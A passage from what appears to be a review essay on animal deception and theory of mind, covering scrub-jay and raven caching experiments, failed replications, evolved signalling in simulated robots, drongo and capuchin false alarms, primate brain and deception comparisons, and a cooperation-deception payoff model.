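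Clayton and others think that a jay uses its own experience as a thief to anticipate what another bird will do. If so, experience matters a great deal, because all three groups had similar brains and the same practice at hiding and finding food. But the comparison rests on seven birds per group, and the statistics compare watched and private sessions within each group, not one group with another. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (*Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, 2012) also suggest a simpler explanation. A neighbour in a separate cage cannot normally reach the storer's worms. Only a jay that has robbed another bird's tray has learned that trays can move between cages, so only that jay has a reason to worry about a neighbour.

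### Which rival saw which tray

A jay that can tell who knows what should also remember which rival watched it hide food. Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When*, reported that scrub-jays do. The jays hid waxworms in ice-cube trays. When they returned, they took trouble to hide the food again if the original watcher was there again, according to Science News' *Jay Watch*.

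The jays in the experiment also responded to the watcher's rank. They re-hid a larger share of their worms when a dominant bird had watched them hide the food than when a subordinate had watched or when they had hidden it alone. High-ranking jays often rob lower-ranking ones, but low-ranking jays never rob their superiors, according to Science News Explores' *Jay Watch*.

These results fit the idea that a jay knows which rivals know about which caches. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the jay links a particular bird with a particular tray and moves the food when it sees the two together again. Dally and colleagues acknowledged that their result does not require a humanlike theory of mind, according to *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals*. Reasoning about future risk, combined with specialised learning, might be enough.

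### Can stress explain re-hiding?

The most detailed of the simpler explanations is a computer simulation by van der Vaart and colleagues. Behavioural explanations in this field tend to need a new rule for every new result, but the "virtual bird" in this simulation has only one learned rule, to hide food far from other birds. The rest of its behaviour comes from models of memory and stress.

The memory model is based on models of human memory. The program stores a record of every time it hides or recovers food. Records fade over time and strengthen with repetition, and recall is noisy. A strong record of hiding food at a site makes the program more likely to search there and less likely to hide more there.

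The program also has a stress level. It rises when a search finds nothing or an onlooker is present, and rises more if the onlooker is dominant. When stress is high, the program hides more food, which includes moving food it has already hidden.

Together, these parts make the program re-hide food hours after an onlooker has gone. The onlooker raises the stress level, so the program moves worms around during the first session, which leaves it with records of hiding worms at many sites that are now empty. Later, when it is alone, it searches those sites and finds them empty. This raises the stress level again, so it re-hides the worms it does find, though by then it has no record of who watched or whether anyone did.

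Van der Vaart and colleagues simulated two scrub-jay experiments 100 times each, using the original number of birds. The simulated birds re-hid more worms after an onlooker had been present, and more after a dominant onlooker than a subordinate one. They also re-hid a larger share from the tray nearer the onlooker. The program's one rule had left few worms in that tray, so more searches failed.

The good fit is less impressive than it sounds, because van der Vaart and colleagues set three adjustable numbers to make the program match the birds, although they report that the results depended only mildly on the exact values. The simulation does support their claim, which is only that reasoning about minds isn't necessary to produce these results. It cannot explain how jays remember who watched. The researchers suggest that seeing the watcher again might revive the stress a jay felt while hiding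 those worms, but this adds another rule to a theory that was attractive mainly because it had so few.

### Eight jays and a robbed tray

The simulation does make predictions that experiments can test. Van der Vaart and colleagues listed four:

- Jays that re-hide food in the later session will also have moved it during the first.
- They will start re-hiding only after several failed searches.
- They will re-hide a larger share from emptier trays.
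- Any source of stress will increase re-hiding, even if no other bird is involved.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last prediction with eight jays. They first repeated the older finding in a stricter test of the stress account. Each jay hid peanut halves in a single tray during two sessions, one with an observer and one in private, and marks on the peanuts showed which session each came from. Later the jays re-hid more of the peanuts they had hidden in front of an observer than of those they had hidden in private. The simulation would not show this preference, because a failed search in it should lead to re-hiding whatever lies nearby, whether or not anyone saw it hidden.

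In the second experiment, the researchers secretly emptied a tray in which each jay had hidden peanuts. The jay then got the tray back along with 40 new peanuts. On another day it got back a tray it had earlier been given with no food to hide. If losing food causes stress and stress causes hiding, jays should hide more peanuts after the theft, but they hid about the same number both times (p = 0.73). They put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray, so they had noticed the loss.

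This is good evidence against the simulation as it stands, but it has gaps. Thom and Clayton tested one of four predictions. They counted how many peanuts the jays hid in the first session but not how often the jays moved each one, so they could not rule out the extra moving that the explanation depends on. They also measured the hiding of new food, which the simulation treats as equivalent to re-hiding old food, though a revised version might not. A jay might also feel uneasy about the particular peanuts it hid in front of an observer, which would explain the shared-tray result without the jay having any idea of what the observer knows.

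### A peephole and a loudspeaker

In all these experiments, the owner had at some point seen the rival watching, so it could have remembered the rival's posture and gaze. Bugnyar and colleagues wanted to test owners that had never seen a rival look at the food or through the opening in question. They tested ten hand-raised ravens in Austria, nearly all in their second year, in two adjoining rooms. The wall between the rooms had two windows with wooden covers, each with a peephole about two centimetres wide that the experimenters could open or close.

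The researchers first recorded how each raven hid cheese and dog food in one room while other ravens were in the next. In the "observed" trials the windows were open. In the "non-observed" trials the windows were covered, and the raven could only hear its neighbours. The peepholes stayed closed throughout.

Each raven then learned what a peephole does. A person in the next room called the raven's name and showed it a piece of cheese through the hole. While the raven watched, the person buried the cheese in the sand, then opened the door and let the raven search. A raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. One male, Rufus, seemed afraid of the peepholes and dropped out, which left nine birds.

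In the test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open and the next room was empty. A hidden loudspeaker played raven sounds recorded during the non-observed trials. Each raven had two of these test trials, mixed in with repeats of the earlier trials. If ravens understood that a bird in the next room could look through the hole, they should behave as they had when the windows were open.

On the whole, the ravens behaved with the peephole open as they did when observed. They finished hiding food faster than in the non-observed trials (p = 0.012) and went back less often to improve a cache (p = 0.024), and neither measure differed significantly between the peephole and observed trials. For speed, however, the p-value for that last comparison was 0.08 after correction for multiple comparisons and would have been about 0.03 without it. With only nine birds, the test could have missed a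 real difference, and the ravens may well have responded less strongly to an open peephole than to an open window.

Gaze cues cannot explain the result, because the ravens had no bird to look at and had never seen another raven use a peephole. They had only their own experience of looking through one. The experiment therefore works like the goggles test for apes, and its result is harder to explain by a learned rule than the result of any of the jay experiments.

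The ravens may still have been reacting to something odd about the recorded sounds, since no trial played them with the peepholes closed. Bugnyar and colleagues answer that wary ravens would have become cautious in general. These ravens kept hiding food and inspected their caches about as often as in the other trials, and cut back only on touching them. Training also put a person on the far side of the peephole, so a raven might have learned that someone is there when a peephole is open. But it would still have to work out that this person threatens food hidden on its own side.

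A bird looking through the open peephole could see only part of the room, so food was safest in the part hidden from it. The ravens made an average of 2.78 caches in the hidden part and 1.78 in the visible part, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). They seem to have registered that another bird might see them without working out what that bird could see.

Bugnyar and colleagues also regard their result as evidence against the stress explanation, because it predicts more hiding and more revisits when a rival is watching, and the ravens revisited their caches less. But van der Vaart and colleagues designed their simulation for scrub-jays and noted that several other species of the crow family hide less food in company, so the result shows only that the stress explanation doesn't extend to ravens.

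### The jay results that did not replicate

Some of the supporting evidence has since weakened. In 2014 Edward Legg and Clayton reported that Eurasian jays hid a larger share of their food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was present. In 2017 Ljerka Ostojić, Clayton and colleagues reported that jays take account of a rival's appetite. Jays preferred to hide peanuts in front of a rival that had eaten its fill of them and so had lost interest in them for a while.

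Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, tested whether jays can combine information about what an observer can see and what it wants. In the first experiment, a jay with one type of nut could hide it in a tray that the observer could see or in one that it couldn't. If jays combined the two, they should have used the out-of-view tray most when the observer still had an appetite for that nut. The median share hidden out of view was 17% in that case and 50% when the observer was full. A second experiment, in which the jays chose which nut to hide, also found no evidence that they combined the two.

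Amodio and colleagues therefore repeated the 2014 experiment twice, the second time with the original procedure and barrier, and the 2017 experiment once. None of the three repeats gave a significant result. In the second repeat of the 2014 experiment, the jays hid a median of 50% of their food out of view when another jay was present and 44% when they were alone. Another, unpublished attempt to repeat the 2017 result also failed.

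Amodio and colleagues worked in the same laboratory as the original researchers, with many of the same birds, so differences in procedure are unlikely to explain the failure to replicate. They acknowledge that seven birds per analysis is too few to detect a small effect, but the original effects were supposed to be large. The jays were also about five years older. In the laboratory, a watching jay never gets at the food, and the owner usually finds it intact a few hours later, so the jays may have learned that there is nothing to guard against. This fits the idea that experience drives cache protection, but it is speculation, and since a similar explanation could be offered for any failed replication, it should carry little weight until someone tests it.

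Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), who were not part of Amodio's team, point in *The elusive perspective of a food thief* to problems across the field, including small samples, inconsistent methods and a tendency to publish mainly positive results. Amodio and colleagues warn against extending their own findings to other species. Eurasian jays have repeatedly adjusted the food they give their mates to what the mates have recently eaten, so the failures may be specific to hiding food.

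Scrub-jays have also produced a negative result, though it is weaker evidence. Brecht, Ostojić and colleagues (2018), in *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays*, had nine scrub-jays hide food while a video of another jay played. The birds did not hide more of the food out of the video's "view" or re-hide more of it later. They may not have taken a silent image on a screen for a rival.

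### Few birds and few laboratories

Clayton is an author of every jay experiment described here, so no independent group has confirmed the scrub-jay findings in this series. Her laboratory deserves credit for publishing its own failed replications. In 2021 no other laboratory kept Eurasian jays, so nobody else could repeat that work. The peephole result comes from a single colony in Austria.

The wider literature has the same problem. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 papers from the past twenty years on how young birds of the crow family develop. The median study had 12 birds, and 21 papers used data collected in Austria. Only 16 of the family's 139 species were studied, and common ravens featured in 45% of the papers.

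### How young birds come to guard their food

Developmental studies could show whether cache protection comes from maturation or learning. The simplest parts of hiding food appear early. Young scrub-jays begin to hide food properly at about 35 days and ravens at about 54, around the age when each species can first retrieve a completely hidden object.

Ravens follow a person's gaze into the distance at about two months old, but follow it around a barrier only at about six months. According to Miller and colleagues, ravens also start hiding food behind barriers at about six months, which suggests that both behaviours may draw on some grasp of what others can see. However, one study of ravens and crows found that juveniles used barriers more than either fledglings or older birds that were not yet adult, so this way of protecting food does not simply improve with age.

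In the months after young ravens leave the nest, experience affects where they put their food in relation to an onlooker and when they defend or recover it. Researchers don't know what the birds learn from this experience. They might learn that food hidden in company is more likely to vanish than food hidden alone, or they might come to understand that what others see depends on where they stand. Miller and colleagues list theory of mind among the main gaps in the developmental research and propose following the same birds over time to see whether cache protection appears together with related skills such as gaze following.

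Such a study could also give some young birds the chance to steal and deny it to others. The groups in the 2001 study had different experiences in one earlier experiment, but all the birds were adults, and nobody had controlled their lives before that.

### Seeing, knowing and believing

The best-supported claim is that ravens and scrub-jays change how they hide food according to whether a rival can see them. Several different behaviours support this, and in ravens the peephole experiment removes the most obvious cue. For Eurasian jays the claim is now doubtful. The further claim that ravens infer from their own experience when an unseen bird could see them is based on nine birds, and the finding needs to be replicated in another colony before it deserves much confidence.

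The evidence that these birds know who knows what is weaker. Some of it comes from the scrub-jays that remembered their watchers, and some from ravens stealing food. Van der Vaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which a raven could see two caches and a competitor could see only one of them. The raven first raided the cache that both could see, as it should if it knew which one the competitor might take. But the raven could also see which way the competitor was facing, so the rule that rivals go after food they have faced would lead to the same choice. Putting the competitor behind a peephole would remove that cue.

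None of these experiments tests for belief. Miller and colleagues write that ravens appear to understand that others have their own beliefs, and cite the peephole experiment. But in that experiment Bugnyar and colleagues tested only whether ravens take account of what others can see, and they describe belief as a more advanced state. A scrub-jay that moves its worms leaves the watcher with a false belief about where they are. The jay benefits from this, but it only needs to get the worms away from the place the watcher saw. To show that the jay attributes a false belief to the watcher, researchers would have to find that it expects the watcher to search the old hiding place.

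## How much deception is possible without any model of other minds?

Scrub-jays can mislead a rival without a concept of belief, by moving their worms. Other animals mislead in more elaborate ways, such as luring prey with false signals, giving false alarms, or switching to a different alarm when the first stops working. Ordering these cases by how much the deceiver can adjust its behaviour shows how elaborate deception can become through natural selection and reward, without theory of mind.

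### Lures and false vibrations

A male firefly flashes in a pattern specific to his species and waits for a female to answer. Females of the genus *Photuris* give the answer that males of other species are waiting for, then eat the males that come to them. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, class this as aggressive mimicry, in which a predator manipulates its prey by sending it signals. They also include the angler fish's lure and the nectar of carnivorous pitcher plants. Plants have no neurons, so functional deception has no minimum brain size.

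The firefly's signal has to match the one the male responds to, but natural selection can produce that match, because females whose flashes attracted more males ate better and left more offspring. The female needs only to respond correctly to a certain pattern of light.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders by vibrating their webs. The owner of a web uses vibrations to detect prey, mates and rivals, so a false signal can bring it within reach. Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox reported in 1993 that *Portia* finds the right signal by trial and error, so it can adapt to a particular victim during a single hunt. This doesn't require a model of the victim's mind, because *Portia* needs only to repeat whatever made the victim come closer.

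### Robots with 33 adjustable numbers

Researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a simulated robot, which they can't do with a firefly or a spider. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square. Two objects in it gave off the same red light. A robot gained a point for every moment it spent at one, the "food", and lost a point for every moment at the other, the "poison". It could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. It could also emit blue light, which the others could see. Emitting the light did not itself add or subtract points.

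A very small neural network controlled each robot. It had 11 inputs, for the red and blue light in view and for contact with food or poison, and three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for its blue light. Every input connected directly to every output, giving 33 connection strengths, or parameters. These were random at first and did not change during a robot's life. After each generation, the program took the best-scoring 200 of the 1,000 robots, then recombined and mutated their parameters to produce 1,000 new robots. The researchers ran this process for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

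Robots that found food stayed beside it, so even random flashing made the area around the food the bluest part of the arena. When the researchers forced the robots to flash at random throughout, the robots evolved to approach blue light within about ten generations. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that flashed near it attracted competitors.

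When light emission could also evolve, the robots emitted less light, especially near the food. At first they emitted light about half the time everywhere. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never emitted light near food, although 11.2% still did so more than half the time.

Mitri and colleagues also measured how much information the robots' light gave about the food's location. They ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained, and recorded the share of time *p* that the food lay in the quarter of each rank. The uncertainty about the food's direction is then H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which reaches its maximum of ln 4, about 1.39, when the light is no guide. The information in the light is (1.39 − H)/1.39, which runs from 0 to 1. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, had dropped sharply by generation 46, and then levelled off above zero. Some information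 remained because the pressure to hide the food weakened as hiding spread. Once blue light was a poor guide, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up beside the food lost little by it.

These robots withheld information, but robots in an earlier experiment did something closer to lying. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) used nearly the same set-up, with 30 parameters, in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. When the program selected individual robots and grouped them with unrelated ones, robots in all 20 runs tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of those runs, the other robots were still attracted to blue light, so the signal drew competitors to the wrong place. These groups gathered less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

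When the program filled each group with identical robots and selected whole groups, the robots evolved honest signalling. They lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight, and their groups did better than groups without lights. The networks were the same size as in the runs that produced deception, so the difference came from selection.

Only ten of the 30 parameters controlled the blue light. A negative connection from the food sensor is enough to turn the light off at the food. The network's only memory was a trace of its last contact with food or poison, which halved in less than a second, so it could not record what another robot had seen. Running the 2009 networks for all 500 generations takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, not counting the simulated physics. Training the one-billion-parameter language model used as an example earlier takes about 15 billion times as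 much.

"Deception" is a strong word for what the robots did, because their world contained only one signal and one thing to compete for, and the researchers built in both. But the robots met the definition of functional deception, and nobody rewarded them for misleading others.

### Cleaner fish with an audience

Unlike a robot of this kind, which follows the same rule whether or not it works, a cleaner fish adjusts its behaviour to its audience. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer the client's mucus, and biting it off is cheating. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter reported in 2006 that clients favour cleaners they have seen cooperating with others. Ana Pinto, Bshary and colleagues found in 2011 that cleaners cheat less when another client is looking on.

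The onlooker gets a better impression of the cleaner than its private behaviour justifies. The cleaner may be managing its reputation, but the rule "don't bite mucus while another client is close" would be enough to produce the same behaviour, and the cleaner could learn it because it loses meals when it cheats near other clients. A version of the ravens' peephole test, with a client that is close but cannot see, would help to distinguish these explanations.

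### Do capuchins need theory of mind to cry wolf?

The false alarms of tufted capuchins, described at the start as an example of all three kinds of deception, come from work in Iguazú National Park in Argentina. In Wheeler (2009), *Monkeys crying wolf?*, the primatologist Brandon Wheeler put banana pieces on small platforms hung from branches. Low-ranking monkeys gave "hiccups", the call for cats and snakes, with no predator in sight, often just outside a platform where another monkey was eating. They did this more when the food was on only one or two platforms, where a dominant can easily keep it to itself, according to Akst (2009), in *Can monkeys mislead?*

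False alarm calls given mostly when they benefit the caller suggest tactical deception, but anxiety could produce the same pattern, because a hungry subordinate is likely to be anxious near a dominant and a pile of bananas. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues tested this in *Feeling anxious?* (2017) and concluded that anxiety is necessary for spontaneous false alarms but does not fully explain when monkeys give them. They think some decision-making may be involved. The monkeys could still have learned from reward when to call, and the results are far from showing that a caller wants the dominant to believe there is a snake. The platform experiments varied where the food was, but not whether the dominant could see that there was no snake.

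During competition over food, capuchins ignored 70.5% of false alarms. To find out how, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, first used 28 acoustic measurements to test whether false alarms sound different. A statistical classifier assigned 44% of calls to the right context (predator, aggression or spontaneous), against 33% by chance. After they allowed for differences between individual callers, accuracy fell to 37%, about the same as chance.

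Researchers then played recordings of false and genuine alarms to monkeys that were not competing for food. The monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and 10 of 12 genuine ones. They ran or climbed away from seven of the false alarms but only two of the genuine ones, though with so few playbacks the difference could be chance. Their reactions evidently depend on the situation rather than the sound of the call.

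A capuchin that ignores an alarm call while feeding at a banana platform may distrust the call. It could equally treat the call as real and decide that a banana is worth the risk. Neither explanation requires the monkey to think about what the caller intends. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt suggest testing whether feeding monkeys also ignore the separate hawk call, which capuchins do not use deceptively. If they ignore it too, they are not guarding against deception in particular.

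Other species respond differently to false alarms. According to *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (2023), these monkeys give more apparently false alarms when competition is high, which is also when listeners respond most. The calls may just be signs of distress. Siberian jays respond according to who is calling. Neighbours sometimes intrude on a pair's territory and give false warnings to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding birds, which fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. To do this, the birds need only remember who used to live with them.

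### The drongo's repertoire

Fork-tailed drongos, black birds of the Kalahari Desert, give the most flexible false alarms of any animal described here. They follow foraging animals such as meerkats and pied babblers and warn them of approaching predators, which lets them spend less time on watch. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take the food once its owner has fled. Drongos get 23% of their food by weight from theft.

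Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos*, watched 64 drongos make 688 attempts at theft. The population used 51 types of false alarm, six of them the drongos' own and 45 imitating other species. Individual birds used between 9 and 32 types, averaging 17. In 42% of false alarms the drongo gave only imitated calls, and in another 27% it combined them with its own.

Varying its alarms helps the drongo because babblers get used to repetition. Flower and colleagues played three alarms, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers that had been given food. The babblers returned to their food sooner after the third alarm when all three were the same, but stayed away as long as before when the third was of a different type. Imitated alarms also kept babblers from their food for longer than the drongo's own alarm did, but an imitated starling alarm worked as well as an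 imitated babbler alarm.

Wild drongos exploit this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed the call 74% of the time. A bird choosing at random among 17 equally common calls would change it 94% of the time, so that rate is not impressive in itself. But the drongos were more likely to change calls after a failure (p = 0.039), and success was more likely when they did (p = 0.045). Science News puts the improvement at more than fourfold. The evidence for both effects is modest and observational, but the playback experiment makes it plausible that changing the call caused the success.

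Some researchers would take this as a sign of theory of mind, because a drongo uses the same calls honestly and dishonestly and adjusts them to its victim. Flower and colleagues don't claim this, and the rule "if that call failed, try another" would explain the switching. Flower told National Geographic that the drongos could show how simple mechanisms produce behaviour that looks complex. In the paper, Flower and colleagues compare the drongos with the malaria parasite and with the influenza virus, which has no behaviour. Both pathogens change their surface proteins and so escape an immune system that has learned to recognise the old ones.

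### What these deceivers lack

Selection and reward can produce misleading behaviour in very small systems, including deceivers that respond to their victims' resistance. But none of these cases shows a deceiver handling a new kind of situation. The robots evolved in the same arena for 500 generations, and *Portia* and the drongo adjust their signals within a routine that they or their ancestors have used many times. The drongo comes closest, since it can imitate many species, but it always uses the imitations in the same way.

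These deceivers also don't choose what their victims will believe. A drongo can signal danger in 17 ways, but it has no other false message. Human hunters can convey a wider range of false messages. Moser and colleagues found aggressive mimicry in 145 of 326 societies, with a median of three forms in each. A Chukchi hunter in Siberia wears a sealskin hat and scratches the ice with seal claws, so that a seal takes him for another seal and lets him approach. A Sirionó hunter in the Amazon imitates a young alligator to bring its mother out of the water, and hunters in the south-eastern United States whistle like hawks so that rabbits freeze. Each hunter gives the animal the false belief that will make it do what he needs. A hunter can copy these methods from his elders without thinking about beliefs, but somebody first had to work out that a seal would mistake a disguised man for another seal.

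These deceivers also don't plan over several steps. A drongo's false alarm works at once or fails, and the drongo never has to keep its later behavior consistent with the deception, as a child does after denying having looked at a toy. The drongo's honest warnings do keep its false ones believable, but this doesn't require a long-term plan, because a bird that simply calls whenever it sees a predator would get the same benefit.

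Researchers could test drongos in the way suggested earlier for capuchins, by checking whether they call less, from the first trial, when the victim can see that there is no predator. Flower and colleagues' playbacks did not test this, because they measured how babblers respond to alarm calls.

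## Do bigger brains make better deceivers and mind-readers?

Drongos and simulated robots show that misleading others takes very little brain. A larger brain might still make an animal better at deception, or give it a theory of mind that a smaller brain cannot support. Biologists have tested this mainly in primates, whose brains range from under two cubic centimetres in mouse lemurs to several hundred in the great apes. They have compared each species' brain size with how often it deceives and how well it does in games and tests. The results conflict, partly because volume and weight are poor measures of what a brain contains.

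### Neurons instead of grams

A macaque's brain weighs six times as much as a raven's but has only three times as many neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published the first large set of neuron counts for parrots and songbirds, the group that includes the crow family. They used isotropic fractionation, in which researchers dissolve a piece of brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, count a small sample and scale up. The table compares two of the bird counts with figures for primates, most of them from Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators. All the figures are rounded, and those for the chimpanzee are estimates.

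| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 380 g | about 28 billion | about 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Common raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Eurasian jay | 3.9 g | 1.1 billion | 0.5 billion |

A gram of macaque brain holds a little over 70 million neurons, a gram of raven brain more than 150 million, and a gram of jay brain about 280 million. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. About half of a raven's or a jay's neurons are there, compared with about a quarter of a macaque's and a fifth of a human's. Most of the remaining neurons in primates are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. A raven therefore has about 70% as many pallial neurons as a macaque, far more than its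 brain mass suggests. A chimpanzee has five or six times as many as a raven, and a human about 13 times as many.

Flight probably explains why birds' neurons are so densely packed. According to *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016), every extra gram makes flying harder, so selection favoured light brains with small, closely packed neurons. Short distances between neurons may also let signals arrive sooner. Brain mass is a misleading measure because it depends on cell size and wiring as well as the number of cells, and these differ between lineages.

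Chappell's example of the resulting confusion is a test of self-control. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in from either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Kabadayi and colleagues gave this test to ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws and added earlier results from seven other bird species. Among the birds, species with larger brains did better, but the pattern did not hold between birds and primates. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains have more than 25 times the volume, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large.

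Neuron counts make these results less surprising, though they don't make ravens and chimpanzees equal. The tube test measures only one simple skill, and some bird species improved with practice, perhaps because they were learning what transparent plastic is.

### Seventy-five stories about primates

No laboratory has tested deception in dozens of primate species, so comparisons between species rely on what field researchers happened to see. Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne, who had seen baboons mislead one another, suspected that many colleagues had similar stories they were too cautious to publish. In *Tactical deception in primates* (1988), they describe sending a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and collecting 75 records, including some already in print.

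In one of their own records, a young baboon approached an adult female who was feeding at a patch of loosened turf. The female made no threat, but the youngster screamed as if she had attacked. The only adult male in the group ran towards them, the female retreated, and the youngster ate. The youngster did this three times within a few minutes. In another record, from the primatologist Frans de Waal, a male chimpanzee sat with his back to a challenger and bared his teeth in a nervous grin when he heard the challenger hooting. He used his fingers to push his lips back over his teeth three times, until the grin stopped, and only then turned to face the challenger.

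Whiten and Byrne sorted the records into 13 types, such as hiding something from view, leading others away from food, and using a third animal as a tool. They concluded that most records clearly involved deceit, but that it was usually uncertain whether the deceiver had any idea what its target saw or thought. The young baboon, like the capuchins that give false alarms, may simply have learned from reward. Observers can easily read too much into such behaviour. For example, Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, found that macaques conceal mating from others by moving away from them, not by getting out of their sight.

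The counts per species are also hard to interpret. Researchers reported all 13 types in baboons, macaques and their relatives, nine in chimpanzees, two in gorillas and none in lemurs. But 59 of the questionnaires went to people who studied baboons, macaques and their relatives, 12 to people who studied chimpanzees and seven to people who studied lemurs and other prosimians. Only three of those seven replied that they had seen no deception. Whiten and Byrne offered three explanations for the gap between chimpanzees and gorillas. Chimpanzees may be cleverer. A gorilla in a small, stable family may have little to gain from deception. Or observers may have watched chimpanzees more closely, since all the chimpanzee examples came from captive animals or wild ones that people fed.

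By 1988 other researchers had also reported behaviour in birds and mantis shrimps that seemed to fit the definition of tactical deception. *Catch me if you can*, a more recent paper, describes the flexible dodging of wild black-striped mice as suggestive of intentional tactical deception.

### Neocortex size and the deception records

Byrne and Whiten kept adding records of deception and corrected for how much attention each species had received. According to *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, their 1992 analysis, baboons and especially chimpanzees still deceived more than expected, and the records included no cases from lemurs and their relatives.

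Byrne and Nadia Corp then compared the records with brain measurements in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). Their sample covered 18 species from all the major primate branches, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. After controlling for how much observers had studied each species, Byrne and Corp found that those with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the group had a significant effect.

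This is the best-known evidence that bigger brains make better deceivers, and it supports the idea that primates evolved large brains to cope with one another. But Byrne did not claim that it shows theory of mind. In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), he attributes the result to rapid learning. A successful deceiver has to keep track of many individuals, their relatives and their past quarrels, "and perhaps even what they know about the current situation". On this account, a large neocortex lets an animal keep track of more and learn faster from each encounter, including how to deceive.

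### Does cooperation predict deception better?

Nine years later McNally and Jackson analysed an enlarged set of records for 24 species, consisting of three prosimians, 17 monkeys and four apes. They suspected that species deceive more when they have more cooperation to exploit. They gave each species one point for each of three behaviours:

- forming coalitions
- sharing food
- helping to care for others' young

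They then estimated how well this score predicted the rate of deception, alongside neocortex size and the number of scientific papers on the species. They also allowed for relatedness between species, because closely related species resemble one another and so are not independent evidence. The table gives the estimated effect of each extra cooperative behaviour and of neocortex size on the logarithm of the deception rate.

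| Animals included | Measure of neocortex | Effect of cooperation | Effect of neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging only | Ratio to rest of brain | 0.96 (p = 0.010) | 0.83 (p = 0.20) |
| Free-ranging and captive | Ratio to rest of brain | 0.72 (p = 0.005) | −0.04 (p = 0.93) |
| Free-ranging only | Volume | 0.97 (p = 0.013) | 0.34 (p = 0.64) |
| Free-ranging and captive | Volume | 0.69 (p = 0.007) | 0.32 (p = 0.51) |

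Cooperation predicted deception in all four regressions, while neocortex size did not predict it in any. This doesn't clearly refute Byrne and Corp. Every regression includes the cooperation score, so the results don't show whether neocortex size alone would have predicted deception in these 24 species. The neocortex estimates are also very imprecise. The first is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with no effect or a large one.

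The cooperation score is also flawed because a species gets the same point whether it shares food daily or was seen doing so once. Well-studied species are more likely to have been seen doing any particular thing, and the count of papers only partly corrects for this. McNally and Jackson describe their data on deception as almost entirely anecdotal and call the analysis initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test.

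### When deception pays

The stronger part of their case is a simple model of why cooperation should produce deceivers. Pairs of animals meet repeatedly. In each round an animal can help its partner, which costs the helper *c* and gives the partner a benefit *b*, or it can do nothing. The model has three kinds of animal:

- **Conditional cooperators** help partners that help them and try to avoid helping those that don't.
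- **Honest defectors** never help and make no effort to hide it. Cooperators still help them by mistake in a share *s* of rounds.
- **Deceivers** never help either, but conceal it, at a cost *d* per round. The concealment fools a cooperator with probability *q*.

A cooperator therefore helps a deceiver if the deception works, or if it fails and the cooperator makes an ordinary mistake. One or the other happens in a fraction *q* + *s* − *qs* of rounds.

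Suppose nearly all the animals are cooperators. Each of them gains *b* − *c* per round, and a lone deceiver gains *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d*. Deceivers spread if they gain more:

*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*

McNally and Jackson use *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, so a cooperator's payoff is 1.0. If deception works 80% of the time, the deceiver gets help in 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.84 of rounds, for a payoff of 1.26. It does better than a cooperator as long as hiding reduces that payoff by less than 0.26. If deception works only half the time, the deceiver gets help in 0.6 of rounds, for a payoff of 0.9, and does worse than a cooperator even if hiding doesn't reduce its payoff. With these values, a deceiver can do better than a cooperator only if its deception works more than 58% of the time. An honest defector gets help in only 0.2 of rounds, for a payoff of 0.3, so it cannot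 spread among cooperators.

If deceivers do spread, they replace the cooperators they exploit, and cooperation collapses. Concealment then brings no benefit, so honest defectors, which put no effort into it, replace the deceivers. With a fixed *q*, deceivers therefore either never spread or soon disappear.

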